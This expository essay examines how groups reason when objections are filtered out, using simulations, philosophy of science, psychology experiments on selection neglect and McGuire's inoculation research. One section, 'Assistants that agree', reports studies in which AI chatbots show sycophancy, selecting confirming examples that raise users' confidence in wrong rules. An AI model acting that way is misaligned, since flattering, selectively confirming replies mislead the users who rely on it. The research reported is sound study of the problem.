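Assaad and colleagues first used NormAN to explain why groups often become more extreme after a discussion. They ran 800 simulations of a world with three possible arguments for the hypothesis and three equally strong ones against it. Groups that leaned one way on their initial evidence usually leaned further that way after 25 rounds of discussion. A true hypothesis tends to generate more evidence for it than against it, so the arguments agents had not yet heard tended to point the same way as those they had. The shift was sharper in larger groups and weaker where each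 agent had few neighbours. A community may therefore grow more confident through discussion even when no counterarguments are being filtered out.

The second experiment varied how agents chose what to pass on. Fifty agents started with one item of evidence each, and any agent could talk to any other. They reached agreement when they shared items at random and, more slowly, when they usually shared whatever they had heard last. But when each agent shared only the item that best supported its current view, their beliefs settled at different levels. The two camps kept repeating their best items, which everyone had already heard, and the weaker items stopped circulating.

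The same thing could happen over the bee paper. Suppose everyone starts at even odds. One field trial favours the claim by 6 to 1, one finding counts against it by 3 to 1, and two more count against it by 2 to 1 each. The critics know all four results, while the group knows only the trial. If each side sends only its best item, the group learns of the 3 to 1 finding and drops to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The critics stay at 1 to 2, or 33%. They keep repeating their best finding, and the group never hears about the other two, which would have lowered it to 33% as well.

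Nobody in this example is dishonest, and leading with one's best argument is sensible when time is short. But unlike the buyer in Milgrom's model, the agents in NormAN never ask what the other side has left out. A group that knew its critics had room for only one finding could ask them for another. NormAN can also keep agents silent until their beliefs have moved far enough from the starting point, which would make it resemble a community with quiet doubters. Assaad and colleagues set that threshold at zero in the second experiment, so almost any agent with an opinion could speak.

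### A source with an answer to everything

NormAN's agents accept whatever evidence reaches them. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, consider a learner who hears the other side and discounts it. The learner cannot check the facts and relies on a continuing stream of reports from one source, such as the bee group's newsletter. At first the learner thinks it 60% likely that the source is trustworthy. The reports have a probability of 80% if it is and 20% if it isn't, which gives them an overall probability of

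0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

When the next issue arrives, Bayes' rule raises the learner's trust in the source to 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.56, or 86%, and the probability of the reports to 71%. Two more issues raise trust to 96% and then 99%, while the probability of the reports approaches 80%. The learner is using reports believed because of the source as evidence that the source can be trusted.

Asher and Hunter note that this can happen even when a new issue only repeats the old ones. A careful Bayesian would not let this happen, since a repeated report adds no new evidence, so on this point the model describes a careless reader better than a rational one.

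Suppose the learner also comes to assume that the newsletter covers everything important, so that anything it omits is probably false. The learner then gradually stops giving any weight to evidence from elsewhere. Asher and Hunter prove that under these conditions the learner cannot learn anything that only other sources support. They call this interpretive blindness.

The natural remedy is to judge the source itself, perhaps by its past accuracy or by whether other sources agree with it. This fails if the source is what Asher and Hunter call argumentatively complete, meaning it can answer every attack, including attacks on its own reliability, and can undermine every reason for trusting its rivals. They model this as a game in which an outsider offers reasons to take a rival source seriously, and the learner accepts a reason only if there is no argument against it. Since the favoured source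 always produces such an argument eventually, the outsider has no winning strategy. An acceptance would show that the learner can still learn, but the outsider can never be certain that the learner can't, because no finite number of refusals shows that the next attempt will also fail.

The outsider can win if the learner changes the rule for accepting reasons and discounts a source's attacks on its rivals, provided the learner has not already ruled those rivals out. In Asher and Hunter's example, the learner then keeps assigning 60% to one body of testimony and 40% to the other, and can go on learning from both.

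A reader of the bee group's newsletter could discount its replies in the same way. If the group would have printed a reply to every letter, whether or not the letter was right, the existence of a reply is no evidence about the claim, and the reader has to judge how good the reply is. Asher and Hunter's examples are partisan news outlets and conspiracy websites, where readers can seldom check anything. Readers of a scientific dispute can often check more, at least if they look up the letter as well as the reply.

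### Critics who never existed

Somebody could still ask Trammell's doubters why they left, but the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in "Counterfactual Philosophers" (2014), was concerned with critics whom nobody can ask. *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci, 2012) describes a talk in which Ballantyne set out the argument. Many people who could have become philosophers chose other careers, and some philosophers died young. If a group of them had examined a working philosopher's best arguments, using methods that philosopher accepts, they would very likely have found reasons to give up some of the conclusions. So the philosopher should take seriously the possibility that some of those beliefs are not rational.

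In reply to objections, Ballantyne said in the talk that critics who share one's methods may still disagree with one's conclusions, and that a philosopher who claims to have a knockdown argument needs reasons for thinking it is one. Another objection was that the missing philosophers would cancel out, since some would have supplied new arguments in favour. He replied by asking the audience to consider two sources who would give conflicting verdicts. Presumably he meant that someone who knows that two good advisers would disagree has no reason to side with either. Such disagreement could weaken a confident belief, but it would not support the opposite one.

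Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much the missing critics can matter. The bee group should lower its confidence for Ballantyne's reasons only if it had not already allowed for unknown objections.

Pigliucci's response was "so what?", because we can only learn objections from critics who exist. When a reader asked what the imaginary philosophers added to the question of whether a counterargument exists, Pigliucci allowed that they might just be a colourful way of asking it. They do at least draw attention to how few people have looked for counterarguments. Pigliucci also thought the worry was more serious in philosophy than in physics, where data rule out far more of the possible theories. According to him, Ballantyne wanted an argument for humility that stopped short of scepticism.

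### Theories nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, uses history to make a similar argument about scientific theories. His *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, describes how mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and then to modern physics. At each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also strongly supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too. Mill suspected the same, writing in *A System of Logic* that there are probably a thousand more possible hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive".

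Both arguments seem to prove too much. Anyone can say of any belief, including the belief that bees have six legs, that an unknown argument might refute it. Stanford makes this complaint about some philosophers on his own side, who devised recipes for generating a rival to any theory. In one such rival, powerful beings manipulate our experience to make the theory look true. This threatens our belief in tables and chairs just as much, so Stanford thinks it poses no special problem for science. Philip Kitcher answers such worries with "give us a rival explanation", and he will then consider whether it is serious.

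Stanford cannot produce the rival, but he can point to a record of serious rivals that turned up later. No comparable record exists for beliefs about how many legs a bee has. His argument therefore threatens a belief only to the extent that similar beliefs have been overturned by ideas that came later. Ballantyne's argument would be more reasonable with the same limit.

In a 2006 review of Stanford's book, the philosopher Tim Lewens raised a narrower version of the objection, that if Stanford is right, perhaps no community whose stock of concepts keeps growing can gain theoretical knowledge. Stanford replied, in letters published in Serendip's *The Nature of Science*, that growth alone would not be enough to support that conclusion. Past scientists' limited concepts might never have kept them from thinking of an important theory, and only history could show that they did. He added that his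 opponents already admit that theories might be wrong, so to be interesting his argument must show that the best theories are at least as likely as not to be fundamentally mistaken. A critic who says only that the bee group might have missed something falls well short of that standard.

*Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* argues that much of the best historical evidence against trusting current theories comes from cases where scientists had already thought of the theory that later won. For the bee group, the decisive objection could likewise be in a letter it has already answered.

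Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, accepts that some theories probably have undiscovered rivals and works out which ones using what amounts to the detection probability. Suppose only 20% of theories lack a serious rival. If scientists have found a rival to 90% of the others, a theory with no known rival has a 71% chance of really having none. If they have found one for only 30% of the others, the chance is 26%. Dellsén lists four rough signs of a good search: a subject that is not too alien to ordinary thinking, scientists who are willing to consider alternatives, a large and skilled community, and plenty of time. Old theories that a few people examined for a short time are therefore a poor guide to whether current theories that many people have examined for decades have undiscovered rivals.

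Dellsén's signs would also be useful to the bee group, but the group would have to measure the size of its community carefully, because only 240 of the thousand people who opened the paper reached the fifth step.

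## Experiments on whether people allow for missing evidence

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people consider how the evidence they see was chosen, by giving them evidence with a known gap and observing what they conclude. The researchers look for selection neglect, the mistake of treating the evidence one sees as if it were a random sample.

### One side of a lawsuit

A union official sues a drugstore for false arrest. He had been visiting its employees on the shop floor for three years when the manager told him to use a back room instead. He refused, and the manager had the police take him away in handcuffs. Anyone who reads only the official's side can roughly guess the store's defense, since the summary of the facts mentions that the union's contract allowed the manager's demand.

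Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave this case and five others to 137 students at San Jose State University. Some students read the arguments for both sides and voted as jurors. The rest read one side's arguments, or only the neutral summary, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The arguments added no facts to the summary. For every case, the instructions reminded the students making predictions that the jurors had seen more than they had.

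Students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5, and those who had read both predicted 11.3. The students who read one side therefore moved towards it, although readers of one side's arguments, like the jurors in Salow's example, should not do so on average.

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true vote. The ranges were about 10.4 votes wide for students given one side's arguments and 11.1 for those given both. The one-sided group was therefore slightly more confident, though its predictions were no better and sometimes worse. Brenner and colleagues think confidence depends mostly on how consistent the available information is, and one lawyer's case is more consistent than two opposing cases.

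The error grew when 203 other students watched actors deliver the arguments as four-minute speeches. These students predicted 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's speech and 7.7 after the defendant's. In the written cases, the error was largest when both sides were strong and evenly matched, which is when a reader most needs to hear both.

Readers of either side would have been right to move towards it if the arguments on both sides were better than anyone would have expected. A further experiment makes this unlikely. Of 149 Stanford students who saw one side, half first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This question cut the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. They had a fair idea of what was missing, but most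 did not use it until asked.

### Numbers that stay off the screen

Lawyers' arguments have no exact value, so nobody can say precisely how wrong each student was. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers instead. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant had to estimate their average. The participant first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

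In one round the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the average is 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 130. The 74 people who did this version of the task answered 119.4 on average. Another 38 people, who also saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number, answered 109.8 on average, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the first group's higher answers.

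An average of 119 suggests that people allowed for about half of what was missing, but few individuals did so. Only about half the participants were consistent enough across rounds to classify, and 87% of those either allowed for the missing numbers completely or ignored them completely.

To find out why, Enke ran one version with 75 people in which the computer showed four of the eight numbers at random, so there was no filter to account for. People should still have moved their estimates towards 100 to allow for the missing four, yet many again averaged only the numbers they could see. They seem to have made the error more because they never thought about the missing numbers than because they misjudged the filter. An on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average error from 0.5 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is full allowance for the missing numbers and 1 is none.

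People were also less likely to ignore the missing numbers when the visible ones were easier to add up. In two versions of the task, every missing number was a 70 whenever the participant had guessed "above", but the visible numbers might be 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the harder version and four 130s in the easier one. If this carries over to arguments, a reader working hard to check twenty technical replies is especially likely to forget the letters that nobody passed on.

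Neither practice with feedback nor seeing other people's answers corrected the error. People who had already done six rounds, and had learned the true average each time, made the same error as beginners. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the answers of two other people who had seen the same numbers, and most participants kept their own answer.

### Trusting silence

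Unlike the computer in Enke's experiment, the sender in a disclosure game has a stake in the receiver's answer, and unravelling should lead the receiver to treat silence as the worst possible news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with a simple version of this game. Senders revealed their private information when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was, unless they played repeatedly with feedback.

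Feedback helped here, though it had not helped Enke's participants. One possible reason is that silence recurs in the same form throughout this game, so a receiver who is disappointed by it several times can learn what it means without understanding why it happens. Enke's participants faced a different set of missing numbers each time and had to work out the lesson for themselves.

Requiring senders to disclose what they know does not solve the problem. *Complex Disclosure*, another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited from doing so, because receivers made systematic mistakes when reading them. A group that has to answer a hard objection could likewise bury the answer in an appendix.

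### When people do notice

The results so far suggest that people take whatever they are shown at face value, but another group of experiments found nearly the opposite.

In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported what they called the weak evidence effect. In one example from the announcement of the work (Brown University, 2011), participants estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. A small subsidy should raise the estimate slightly or leave it unchanged, and a separate group who saw only the sentence about the bill rated it as evidence in favour. But participants who read that sentence before answering gave lower estimates than those who had not.

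The effect also appeared in politics. David Scharfenberg's *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (2011) describes an experiment with 98 people on the race for the House of Representatives, held a month before the 2010 midterm elections. Some participants read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado, which made them less inclined to expect a Republican victory.

Fernbach regarded this as an error. He told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak item and neglect everything else they know, and that all five experiments had asked for quick, intuitive judgments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* disagreed, arguing that a rational reader also asks why somebody reported this evidence. If a $250 credit is the best news anyone can offer about electric cars, the outlook for them must be poor. This would be a good defence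 if an advocate had chosen the sentence about the credit. In the experiment it was part of the question, so readers who reasoned this way were treating the psychologists as advocates.

The case that people draw sensible inferences from missing evidence is stronger with faint praise. If a referee says only that a student, James, has very good handwriting, this hurts James's chances, although good handwriting is no fault. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn studied the effect in a 2013 article. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) explain that it depends on the referee leaving out something better that they would be expected to know. The effect disappears when the source is not in a position to know more, so a librarian who praises James's handwriting does him no harm, because a librarian has no reason to know about his mathematics.

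A conference paper from Hahn's group models this using Bayes' rule and a quantity called epistemic closure, roughly the extent to which the listener can assume the speaker has said everything relevant. A listener who hears only that someone has good handwriting updates on "good handwriting" when closure is low, but on "good handwriting and nothing else" when it is high, which can lower the listener's opinion of the person. The model fitted the group's experimental data well without any adjustable parameters.

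### The Stick Contest

Barnett and colleagues wanted to know whether weak evidence backfires because listeners think about how the speaker chose it. Their game uses five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. The sticks are hidden from a judge, but two contestants can see all five, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length of the five sticks is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. The judge knows that the contestants can see every stick and what each needs to win.

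The 723 participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which ones each contestant would show. They then acted as judges and marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the weak evidence condition, the contestant arguing for "long" showed a six-inch stick, or the one arguing for "short" showed a four-inch stick.

The correct answer depends on how the contestant chose. Suppose every whole number of inches is equally likely. If the contestant picked the six-inch stick at random, the chance that the average is above five inches is about 54%. If the contestant showed the longest stick, none of the others can be longer than six inches, and the chance is about 3%.

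Two thirds of the participants had said that contestants would show their strongest stick. After these participants saw weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7, so the stick counted against the person who showed it. The other third had expected contestants to hold back their best stick at first, and their belief averaged 50.1.

The suspicious participants adjusted their answers in the right direction, but not by much. An answer of 35 would make sense for someone who thought there was a 46% chance that the contestant had chosen the longest stick and a 54% chance that the pick was random. Yet these participants had just said that they expected to be shown the strongest stick. They may have been unsure of this, or they may have made the right inference too weakly, as we would expect from Enke's averages.

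The result also leaves some room for another explanation, that people have a minimum standard in mind and count anything below it as evidence against, whoever supplied it. When Barnett and colleagues fitted both accounts to the data, the one in which listeners think about the contestant's choice did better, but the difference between the two accounts' scores was small compared with the uncertainty in them. The researchers also measured what people expected of contestants rather than trying to change it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

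### A motive is not enough

People do not always allow for missing evidence, even when the speaker's motive is obvious. The contestants' motives were obvious, but so was the position of the lawyers in Brenner and colleagues' cases, and the students still believed the lawyers.

A better explanation is that most of the people who allowed for missing evidence had some reason to think about what it might be. Participants in the Stick Contest had to imagine choosing a stick before they judged one. Barnett and colleagues say they are not claiming that people reason this way spontaneously. The question that reduced the error among the Stanford students, and the hint that reduced it among Enke's participants, similarly prompted them to think about what was missing. Readers of a reference already know that it should mention ability, so they notice when it doesn't.

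Weak evidence may also prompt people to ask what has been left out. A judge who knows that sticks can be nine inches long can see that six inches is poor, and a $250 credit sounds small to anyone who has priced a car. Both make people wonder whether that is all there is, whereas a good speech from one lawyer does not. If this is right, the bee group's sceptics are more likely than its members to ask what is missing from a page of easy replies, because they see a thin defence where the members see twenty successes in a row. None of these experiments tested the idea by giving the same selected evidence to people on both sides.

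*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to examine the drawbacks of constant vigilance. In its example, an investigator paid by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners, who assume that speakers want to inform them, learn quickly from honest speakers but are easily misled by biased ones. Vigilant listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. They get closer to the truth even when the speaker cares only about persuading them, but they learn more slowly. A group whose critics are mostly honest would therefore learn more slowly if it treated them all as advocates. The simulation does not show whether people are credulous or vigilant listeners.

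### Assistants that agree

AI chatbots have given people a new source of selected evidence. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user when agreement is not warranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured very different behaviors as sycophancy, from accepting a user's factual mistakes to taking the user's side in a quarrel. Not all of these behaviors involve selecting evidence.

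*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a filter. A user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these for examples drawn from the world and updates on them using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a thousand users each give explanation A a 60% chance and explanation B a 40% chance, and 600 of them mention A to the chatbot while 400 mention B. After enough examples, the first 600 will be almost certain of A and the other 400 almost certain of B. This happens whichever explanation is true, and the average belief in A stays at 60%, so the users as a whole learn nothing. Yet each user has repeatedly checked a guess and found it confirmed. An honest chatbot would have led all thousand to the same answer.

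Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed participants further examples, and in each round they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

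| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who believes the rule is "goes up by two" and sees 8, 10, 12 learns very little, because the sequence fits both that narrow rule and the true one. The participants became more confident anyway. The chatbot with no special instructions did about as much harm as the one instructed to confirm. The success rate was 11.8% with a fifth chatbot, which was instructed to praise participants but given no instructions about examples, so the praise itself may matter less than the choice of examples.

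The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots in how many people found the rule could be due to chance, but the difference in people's confidence could not. In the random group, 16% of participants left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their rule. If the people who left were stuck, the 29.5% is too high. Newer models may also give different kinds of examples.

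Enke's participants had just passed a quiz on how their evidence was filtered, but these people did not know how the chatbot chose what to show them. They wrongly assumed an honest source, which is more forgivable than ignoring a known filter. But users may not notice the selection on their own. Batista and Griffiths report that people in a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) rated sycophantic chatbots as less biased than others. They also describe work by Leung and Urminsky (2025) on ordinary web searches, in which people typed narrow terms that matched what they already believed, such as "caffeine health risks", and did not realise that this had shaped the results.

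A member of the bee group who asks a chatbot whether the paper is sound could have the same experience. Asking for the strongest objections might work better, but none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot would supply them.

### From students to toxicologists

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who spent less than an hour on a question they had no reason to care about. In one way this makes the results more worrying, because nobody in Brenner and colleagues' study wanted the drugstore to lose, so wishful thinking can't explain the error. A group defending its own paper would be tempted by wishful thinking as well. Brenner and colleagues mention that real clients who watch a mock trial are often dismayed by the strength of the other side's case, even when they already knew its general form.

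A toxicologist knows what a serious objection to a field trial looks like and who would be likely to raise it, so she is more likely than a layperson to think of one that is missing. But training in toxicology does not teach her to notice when objections have been filtered out, and the disclosure experiments suggest that people need repeated feedback to learn this. In a long scientific dispute, a group may wait ten years to learn whether it was right about one claim.

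Neglecting selection can mislead people more when their colleagues are skilled. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people make investment decisions after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. Participants neglected selection and were too optimistic, especially when the other investors were more sophisticated. Good investors pick good projects, so their results are a more flattering sample of all the available projects. Similarly, a newcomer to the bee group who sees only the objections that its cleverest members chose to answer may get a rosier picture than someone who joins a group that answers letters at random.

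These experiments don't measure how large the error is in a real research community. Enke's task had a correct answer, and participants knew exactly how many values were missing. Nobody knows how many objections to a disputed claim are missing, and experts also argue with one another over months, which the participants could not do. A closer test would give toxicologists the group's twenty letters and replies, tell half of them that a colleague had picked the letters because they were easy to answer, and compare how much each half changed their views. If both halves changed their views equally, toxicologists would be making the same mistake as the students.

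## Experiments on how weak objections affect later persuasion

In the early 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire began testing whether practice in answering weak objections changes how people respond to strong ones. He compared this practice to vaccination. A person raised in a germ-free environment seems healthy but falls ill at the first infection, whereas a dose of weakened virus would have built up their defences. McGuire thought people avoid arguments against many of their beliefs, which leaves them confident in those beliefs but easily shaken.

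### McGuire's experiments

McGuire looked for such beliefs among "cultural truisms", which almost nobody had heard questioned. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) used four: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis, that penicillin has almost always been of great benefit, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor once a year.

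The participants were 168 University of Illinois students who thought they were taking a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words. A supportive passage gave two arguments for the belief, while a refutational passage mentioned two objections and refuted them. An attack then developed two objections in detail, with facts that sounded authoritative. These were either the objections the students had just seen refuted or new ones. For example, a student might read why yearly check-ups would not swamp the medical system, and then read the new objection that check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs.

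The students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Those who had read nothing on a topic averaged 12.44.

| What students read before the attack | Belief after an attack using the same objections | Belief after an attack using new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then refuted objections | 11.68 | 11.30 |
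| Refuted objections, then supporting arguments | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Reading a refutation protected students almost completely against stronger versions of the same objections, but did nothing against new ones. Students who had also read supporting arguments resisted both kinds fairly well. The passages had much the same effect when students read them after the attacking arguments instead of before.

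Students' confidence in their beliefs before an attack was a poor predictor of how well they resisted it. Those who had read only supporting arguments began as the most confident, at 13.48, but after the attack their confidence was almost as low as that of students who had read nothing. Students who had read only refutations were no more confident than the control group before the attack.

Two earlier experiments had found that refutations did protect people against new objections. Papageorgis and McGuire had designed one of them to test this. Both experiments left time between the refutation and the attack, two days in one and a week in the other, whereas in this experiment the attack followed immediately. To explain the difference, McGuire proposed that a refuted objection alerts people that somebody could attack their belief, and that they then spend the next few days finding reasons to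 support it. This would also explain why adding supporting arguments helped, since it gave students those reasons immediately. He had predicted that supporting arguments would help most against new objections, but he added the idea that people need time to find their own reasons only after seeing the results.

### Sixty years of follow-up

In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961. At three Dutch universities, 679 students read refuted objections, supporting arguments or nothing about two beliefs. One was that antibiotics have been of great importance, and the other was that investing in education is important. The attack on these beliefs came two to seven days later.

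Students who had seen refuted objections lost 1.4 points on the 15-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those who had read supporting arguments and 2.2 for those who had read nothing. Most of the advantage over reading nothing came from the education topic, where students who had seen refuted objections lost 1.7 points and those who had read nothing lost 3.0. For antibiotics, the losses were 1.1 and 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics passages, which were sixty years old, may no longer have been convincing.

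They also excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief, and they measured those beliefs after the students had read the first passages. They would therefore have excluded anyone whose belief the refuted objections had already weakened before the attack, making inoculation look more effective than it was. The three groups ended up similar in size, so this probably made little difference.

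In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 comparisons in a meta-analysis. Inoculation was better than no treatment at protecting people against later persuasion, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and better than giving them supporting arguments, by about 0.2. Refuting one set of objections protected people about as well against different objections as against the same ones. These averages exclude McGuire's experiments because he had not reported enough statistics.

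McGuire's theory predicts that people resist more when the treatment makes them feel more threatened, and that resistance first grows with time and then fades. Banas and Rains found no significant sign of either. So the protection against new objections seems real, but McGuire's explanation of it is in doubt.

### When resistance is justified

Researchers in this tradition usually count resistance to the attack as a success. That made sense to McGuire, who had picked beliefs that everybody took for granted, such as the value of yearly chest X-rays. But doctors have since given up yearly chest X-rays for healthy people, and when Fransen and colleagues asked 56 students about the original truisms, none of the truisms reached the average of 13 points needed to qualify. McGuire also told his participants afterwards that he had written all the passages as propaganda, without necessarily paying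 any attention to the evidence, so the passages could have protected a false belief just as well as a true one.

Whether resistance is justified depends on what the person has learned. A reader who gives the bee group's claim a 70% chance and then hears a strong objection, with a likelihood ratio of one sixth, should drop to 28%. If the reader has already seen a sound refutation of that objection, hearing it again should have little effect. Most of the resistance to repeated objections in McGuire's experiment could therefore be reasonable, provided the refutations were sound.

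Refuting other objections is no reason to give a new one less weight if the reader can judge it on its merits. Suppose the twenty refuted letters came from experts who had searched hard, and rightly raised the reader's confidence to 90%. The strong objection should still cut the odds by a factor of six, just as it would for a reader who started at 70%. This reader's confidence should therefore fall to 60%, which is higher than the other reader's only because it started higher.

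Readers often can't judge an objection directly and have to go by who is making it. Suppose half of all critics are careful and half are careless, and that 70% of a careful critic's objections are sound, compared with 10% of a careless critic's. An objection from an unknown critic then has a 40% chance of being sound. After two unsound objections from the same person, the chance that their third is sound falls to 16%, but the chance for an unconnected critic is still 40%. A member of the bee group who has read two silly letters from a newspaper reader can reasonably skip the third, but has learned nothing about the toxicologist whose letter is next.

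McGuire's explanation for the protection against new objections also suggests that this protection is only partly justified. If people who feel their belief is vulnerable look only for arguments in its favour, they will find some whether or not the belief is true, so they should give those arguments less weight than if they had also looked for arguments against it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

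To find out whether people have become better at judging messages, researchers have to show them both sound and unsound ones. Suppose a member of the bee group reads ten sound and ten unsound objections, and rejects six of the unsound ones and two of the sound ones. After some training, the member rejects eight of the unsound ones and four of the sound ones. The member has become more suspicious of objections in general, but no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. If the researchers had shown only unsound objections, they could have mistaken this suspicion for better judgment.

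That calculation comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general bias towards one answer. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes how it started an argument over modern inoculation. Much of the recent research teaches people to spot manipulative techniques, such as playing on the emotions, and then asks them to judge news stories. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed a set of these studies and found that participants had become more sceptical of both true and false stories, but no better at telling them apart. An independent experiment the next year found the same.

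Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information. According to Stafford, it found no increase in general suspicion. Stafford's main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake stories that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it.

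The larger analysis is good evidence that some training improves judgement, at least with the kinds of stories it used. It is less informative about a group that refutes objections to its own claim, because the games and videos teach people to recognise a manipulative style, while McGuire's students learned answers to particular arguments. Fransen and colleagues stress this difference, and think McGuire's method works by strengthening a belief people already hold. For example, learning to recognise emotional language would not make a bee group better at judging an unemotional letter about mites.

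### "The Cowpox of Doubt"

In "The Cowpox of Doubt" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea of inoculation to people who promote rational thinking by mocking homeopathy, creationism and the idea that the moon landings were faked. He agreed that these beliefs are wrong, but objected that the people mocking them have never felt tempted by them. He argued that someone who refutes such beliefs a hundred times for fun comes to think that all false beliefs are obviously false, and that wondering whether one might be wrong is a waste of time. Alexander feared that refuting easy targets makes people immune to doubt, much as cowpox makes them immune to smallpox.

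He also thought easy targets make people careless. Sceptics often say no study has ever found homeopathy effective, but dozens have, including large randomised trials. They also say homeopaths don't realise their remedies may contain no molecules of the active substance, but nearly all homeopaths know this, and it is part of their theory. These mistakes have no consequence when the conclusion is right anyway, but the same habits cause trouble in a dispute where the answer is unclear.

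Alexander had got the idea from another blog. *Measles and the Inoculation Effect* describes the risk of arguing badly for a good cause. One person says that global warming must be real because last summer was hot, and another replies that the winter was the coldest on record. When somebody later presents climate data, the second person has stopped listening. In the bee dispute, the newspaper readers who wrote in about the weather may have made the audience less willing to listen to a toxicologist who agrees with them.

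The experiments support this second worry fairly well. They show that refuting some objections to a belief can make people resist other objections to it later, even much stronger ones. Alexander's larger claim is that practice refuting homeopathy makes people overconfident about unrelated questions. McGuire's experiments did not test this, because the refuted objections and the later attack always concerned the same belief. Alexander doubted that reading about creationism would affect how anyone judges a dispassionate dispute in cosmology. He was more concerned about questions on which a person's family and friends all agree.

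McGuire thought refuted objections make people resist later persuasion by making them feel vulnerable, while Alexander thought they do so by making people feel safe. McGuire's students were no more confident after reading refutations, which counts against Alexander's explanation, but reading two refutations in five minutes is quite different from enjoying years of debunking among friends. McGuire also suspected that his results would not carry over to openly controversial beliefs, because people who hold them already know that others attack them. Most beliefs that a research community argues about are openly controversial.

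### Choosing opponents who are easy to refute

McGuire's students had to read what he gave them, but members of a research community choose most of their own reading. Later experiments suggested that people mainly avoid good opposing arguments, whereas McGuire had assumed that they avoid opposing arguments in general.

Aaron Lowin (1967) offered political literature to supporters of the candidates in the 1964 US presidential election. They were more interested in material favouring their own candidate if its arguments were strong, and in material favouring the opponent if its arguments looked easy to refute. Kleinhesselink and Edwards (1975) found a similar pattern with students listening to arguments about legalising marijuana. Static partly drowned out the recording, and the students could press a button to clear it. Those who disagreed with the speaker pressed it more during arguments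 that were easy to refute than during hard ones.

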